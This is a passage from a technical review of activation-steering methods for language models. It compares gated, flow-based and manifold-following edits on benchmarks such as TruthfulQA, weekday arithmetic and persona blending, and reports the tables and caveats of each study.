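g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)),

where p sets how unusual a prompt must be before steering weakens. With p = 0.8, a prompt at r = 0.7 gets full strength, one at r = 0.9 gets half, and one less familiar than every reference prompt gets none. The same value applies to the whole answer. AcT's transport support, by contrast, checks each coordinate of each token separately.

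Dalili and colleagues also built a simpler gate for use with any steering method. It measures the distance from the prompt to its 32nd-nearest source example. The table shows results on Llama3.1-8B for edits fitted on TruthfulQA.

| Edit | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 61.6% | 48.7% |
| CAA | 61.0% | 59.8% | 15.8% |
| CAA, simple gate | 58.6% | 61.6% | 48.9% |
| ODESteer | 62.5% | 60.4% | 20.4% |
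| ODESteer, simple gate | 58.2% | 61.6% | 49.5% |
| Cobras | 68.1% | 48.5% | 1.3% |
| Cobras, simple gate | 63.6% | 61.6% | 47.7% |
| Cobras, support gate | 64.8% | 61.6% | 48.6% |

The simple gate protected the model's other abilities as well with the fixed vector as with Cobras, so this protection comes from deciding when to steer rather than from the bridge. With the same gate on both, Cobras still scored 5 points higher than CAA on TruthfulQA.

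The gate's output may depend partly on the format of the prompts. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts included worked examples, while the TruthfulQA prompts did not. At p = 0.7, the support gate kept an average of 50% and 31% of the steering strength on two sets of factual questions in the TruthfulQA format, compared with 7% on GSM8K and none on MMLU. A mathematics problem in the TruthfulQA format might therefore get more steering than the GSM8K problems did.

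### Computation, data and interpretability

Adding a fixed vector takes almost no extra computation during generation, while a flow has to compute its direction several times for each edited token.

| Method | What sets the direction | Evaluations per edited token | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowSteer | Activation | Chosen by the solver | 2–7% fewer tokens per second |
| FLAS | Activation, earlier tokens, description | 3 | 39–52% more time per token |
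| UniSteer | Activation, token position, descriptions | About 20–60 on most benchmarks | Not reported |
| Cobras | Activation, stored examples | 10 | 32% more time per token |

FlowSteer adds little computation because it edits activations only at paragraph breaks. It also shortens answers, which saves more time than the steering adds. On R1-7B, an average answer took 113 seconds with FlowSteer, 124 with SEAL and 141 without steering. On QwQ-32B, SEAL was slightly faster than FlowSteer. Cobras can reduce its slowdown to 7% by using a quarter of the examples and two steps, but this lowers its TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points.

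Overfitting is a more serious concern, because a finite target set is a sample of the target distribution. A network that minimized the flow-matching loss perfectly would move each training activation exactly onto a stored target example, erasing whatever else the activation encoded. For R1-1.5B, FlowSteer trained a network of about 50 million weights with roughly 1,000 passes over 54,796 pairs of activations. The network improved results on new problems, so it did more than memorize. But the distances to the target were measured on training problems and may overstate the match on new text.

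Networks that take descriptions as input need to train on many concepts and many examples. FLAS did better than prompting on new concepts only when it trained on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. UniSteer used about 270,000 source examples. A difference of means can work with a few dozen pairs, so these methods make most sense for a developer who wants to steer many behaviours and can train one network for all of them.

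A flow is also harder to inspect than a vector. Researchers can directly compare, add or reverse vectors, but a flow has a different displacement for each activation. In FLAS, the displacements at different tokens of the same text had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. This may matter less in practice, because Ong and colleagues found that comparing vectors poorly predicts their side effects. With either kind of edit, a developer has to measure side effects on the generated text.

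## Following the curve of natural activations

If steering damages text because it moves activations off-distribution, an edit that keeps them in natural regions should also keep the model's behaviour natural. This is hard to test on toxicity or honesty, because nobody knows what shape the activations for these concepts form. It is easier to test on ordered concepts such as days of the week, because researchers know which values lie between the start and the end and can check whether a partial edit produces them.

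### A straight line between two weekdays

An activation manifold is a smooth curve or surface that a model's natural activations lie close to. It has far fewer dimensions than the full activation space. For the days of the week, the manifold is roughly a circle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the seven days are evenly spaced. Adding the Thursday mean minus the Monday mean moves a Monday activation in a straight line to Thursday. Halfway there, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.22 from the farthest, Saturday, so it does not clearly represent any day. Halfway along the curve, it would be 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday. The problem is much smaller for short moves. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the straight line is still 0.90 from the centre.

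The same vector also fails on other days. Added to a Tuesday activation, it should give Friday, but the result is 1.76 from the centre, and the nearest day is Thursday. Moving three days forward requires a different displacement for each day. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators along a learned curve, writes such an edit as

h′ = h + γ(z + α) − γ(z),

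where γ is the curve, z is the activation's position along it and α is how far to move. If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the displacement is αw for every activation, which is fixed-vector steering.

### Fitting the curve and scoring the output

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes on Llama 3.1 8B. They used simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

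They took each prompt's last-token activation at layer 28, a late layer, and kept the 64 directions with the most variance. They then averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the averages. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.

A second curve describes the model's natural behaviour. For each prompt, they recorded the probability the model gave to each possible answer and the total for all other tokens, then averaged these distributions over prompts with the same correct answer. The weekday averages also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to the right day and some of the rest to the neighbouring days.

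To score a steering path, the researchers took 50 points along it and measured how far the output at each point was from the nearest point on the curve of natural outputs. The distance between two distributions p and q is

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is 0 when they are identical. Suppose the natural output for each day gives that day 80% and each neighbour 10%. A steered output with 70% on Tuesday and 15% on each neighbour is only 0.007 from the natural Tuesday output. An output split equally between Monday and Thursday is at least 0.46 from the natural output for any day.

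The table shows the distances added up along the path, averaged over pairs of start and end values. Lower scores are more natural.

| Task | Curved steering | Straight steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Curved steering was about 2.8 times as natural on average. It moved probability through the intermediate days in order. Under straight steering, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of the path unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day.

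The same method can control two properties separately. In another test, Llama read a long random walk on a 5 × 5 grid whose positions were named with arbitrary words, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one dimension of the sheet changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged. In a test on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, questions with bigger additions made the model less certain of the day, and each level of certainty had its own loop. Steering around one loop changed the day but kept the level of certainty roughly the same.

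### From natural outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of natural outputs, such as from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started with a straight line between the average activations for the two endpoints and adjusted it until the model's outputs matched 20 target distributions as closely as possible. The search objective did not include the activation curve.

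The paths bent towards the curve anyway. The researchers measured how closely they followed it with an R² that equals 1 when a path lies exactly on the curve. R² was 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's behaviour, but the recovery was incomplete, especially for ages. On every task except weekdays, the search also included a small penalty for activations of unusual length, to keep it out of what the paper calls a "high-norm shortcut basin". Activations far from the curve can apparently produce natural outputs too, so using natural activations may be a safe way to get natural behaviour, but not the only way.

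### How much of the gain comes from the curve

In the main comparison, curved steering replaced only the 64-dimensional part of the activation and left the rest unchanged. Straight steering replaced the whole activation with a blend of two averages, which erased everything specific to the prompt. Part of the 2.8-fold advantage could therefore come from replacing less of the activation rather than from following the curve.

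Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, where they confined both edits to 64 dimensions and used the two methods as baselines on the same four tasks. The curve then had almost no advantage. Their own method learns a path through the full activation space. In the table, lower scores again mean more natural results, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

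| Task | Score, straight | Score, fitted curve | Score, learned path | Final probability of target, straight or fitted curve | Final probability of target, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 4.9% | 20.2% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 12.8% | 46.7% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 13.8% | 78.5% |

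This doesn't refute the original result, because the 64-dimensional edits barely steered the model in these runs. For weekdays, only 29% of pairs had the target as the most likely token at the end of the path. Two edits that both have little effect will get similar scores. A fair test would confine both paths to the same dimensions and confirm that both reach the target.

The table also shows a weakness in the score. The score measures the distance to the nearest natural output, whichever answer that output represents, so an edit that does nothing scores very well. Oozeer and colleagues give this as a reason the baselines look more natural than the learned path on letters and ages.

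### Learning the path without labels

Fitting the curve requires the correct answer for every prompt and a decision about whether the answers form a line or a loop. Oozeer and colleagues avoided both requirements by using an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each activation into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the activation from them. They trained the encoder so that the distance between two compressed activations matches the distance between the model's corresponding outputs. This method requires a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, but no labels for individual prompts.

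To steer, the program searches for the shortest path between two activations as measured through the encoder. A small step Δ has length

√(‖JΔ‖² + ε‖Δ‖²),

where J describes how the compressed numbers change with the activation, and ε is a small constant. Steps that leave the output unchanged cost almost nothing, so the shortest path avoids detours through unrelated outputs.

The learned path was about 12 times as natural as the better baseline on weekdays and 2.4 times as natural on months, but less natural than both baselines on letters and ages. On ages, the largest task, it passed through only 14% of the intermediate values, compared with 95% for the fitted curve.

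The weekday and month results may come less from the path's shape than from the space it lies in. The learned path replaces the full activation, while the baselines replace only 64 dimensions. All the methods steer between the same averages, so the learned path's higher target probability at the end must come from replacing more of the activation. Encoders trained on the 64-dimensional activations steered no better than a straight line. The search for the learned path starts from a straight line through the full space, but the study does not report how natural that line would be, so we can't tell how much bending the path contributes to the results.

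### Steering a predicted distribution

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a case where the intended output is an entire distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely followed the same curve. When the researchers varied the curve's mean from 300 to 700 and kept its standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a smooth curved path.

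They then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the spread at 100. Adding half the difference between the activation means for 700 and 300 moved the predictions in the right direction, but they were far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Following a spline through the activation means kept the spread much closer to 100.

For example, an equal mixture of two bell curves centered at 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. An edit that produced this mixture would pass a check of the mean alone.

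A wide prediction can be natural, though. When the input numbers switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the unedited model's predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again, which is reasonable after such a change. The wide prediction under straight steering is a failure because the edit was not supposed to change the spread. Whether an output is faithful therefore depends on what the edit was meant to change, not just on whether the activations stay in a natural region.

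### Natural activations with the wrong content

The naturalness scores and distribution distances measure how closely a set of activations or outputs resembles what the model would produce. But a set of activations can match the natural distribution as a whole without each activation keeping its own content.

Suppose an edit should move every weekday three days forward, and the source set contains all seven days equally often. The target set does too, so the two distributions are identical, and the optimal transport map between them leaves every activation where it is. Rotating the circle by three days also matches the target perfectly, but so does rotating it by two. As with covariance matching, many maps meet the condition, and here the one that moves activations least is wrong. Choosing the right map requires knowing which target belongs to which source, and two unpaired sets of texts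 don't contain that information.

The distinction also matters for methods that repair an activation after steering. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, used flow matching on one billion activations from ordinary web text to train a network that turns random noise into activations closely resembling those of Llama 8B. The Fréchet distance between generated and real activations was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real ones. If every activation were replaced with one of these samples, the overall distribution would look almost natural, but the model would produce nonsense because the samples are unrelated to the prompt.

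Luo and colleagues instead start from the steered activation. They add a fixed vector, mix the result with an equal weight of noise, and use the network to remove the noise in 20 steps. More noise allows larger corrections but preserves less of the original activation. When they added and removed noise on unsteered activations from ordinary text, the language model's loss rose by 0.05 for the base model and 0.09 for the chat version. These small increases show that the process itself loses some information. Luo and colleagues suggest that also giving the network the clean activation could reduce this loss.

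Curved steering can also lose content specific to individual prompts. The method of Wurgaft and colleagues keeps everything outside its 64 dimensions, but inside them it replaces the activation with a point on the curve, which removes any differences there between prompts with the same answer. The edit h + γ(z + α) − γ(z) preserves more of this content because it adds a displacement, so an activation that started slightly off the curve keeps its offset.

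### From ordered concepts to traits

The weekday experiments are a favourable case for curved steering because the days have a known order, each day has natural examples, and the model outputs the day as its next token. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they have not tested refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, which appear over many tokens and are harder to identify from the output.

The usual data for toxicity or honesty would not define a curve, because a source set and a target set give only two averages, and the natural spline through two points is a straight line. Fitting a curve would require texts with intermediate degrees of toxicity, or some other way to learn the shape between the two sets. The route also matters less when the aim is to remove a behaviour completely, because straight and curved steering can end at the same point. Curved steering should therefore help most at partial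 strengths.

*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) provides some direct evidence on character. Xu, Xu and Wu averaged the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as they played each of about 2,000 personas, then linked each persona to its nearest neighbours. They blended two personas by following the shortest path through these links, so every intermediate point lay near personas the model had played.

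The gain depended on how strongly the path bent. For the quarter of persona pairs with the greatest bend, answers at intermediate points along the curve had an average similarity to one another of 0.72 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.58 for a straight line. For the quarter with the least bend, the two methods performed about equally. Three human annotators rated dialogues from curved paths more natural, at 3.82 out of 5 compared with 3.41 for straight lines. A weakness of the similarity score is that a model that kept repeating itself would also score well.

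This study still edits activations by adding a fixed vector. The path determines the vector for a given blend of personas, and the program adds that vector to the activation regardless of where the activation lies. The result therefore supports choosing vectors from natural examples, but it doesn't show that each activation needs its own vector.

Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence on single traits. In the chat version of Llama 8B, repairing the steered activations made the model express three character traits more strongly at the same fluency, across a range of steering strengths. For an evil persona, the repaired edit at strength 3 was as fluent as the plain vector at strength 2, although both scored only 34 out of 100. In a separate test of positive sentiment on Llama 1B, steering improved as the repair network became a better model of natural activations, as expected if leaving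 the natural region causes part of the damage. The repair helped most when the steering vector was longer than a typical activation, so these results are weaker evidence about moderate steering.

The path is probably straighter for some concepts than for others. *MetaSteer* (2026) found such variation when it tracked how hidden states move under steering. Some traits may not have a continuous path at all. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate basins, and that later layers pull a slightly disturbed activation back into its original basin. Steering would then work by pushing activations from one basin into another, an idea the study explores with refusal and with the language of the output. If refusal works this way, a weak edit would do almost nothing and a slightly stronger one would switch the behaviour,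 whether the path was straight or curved.
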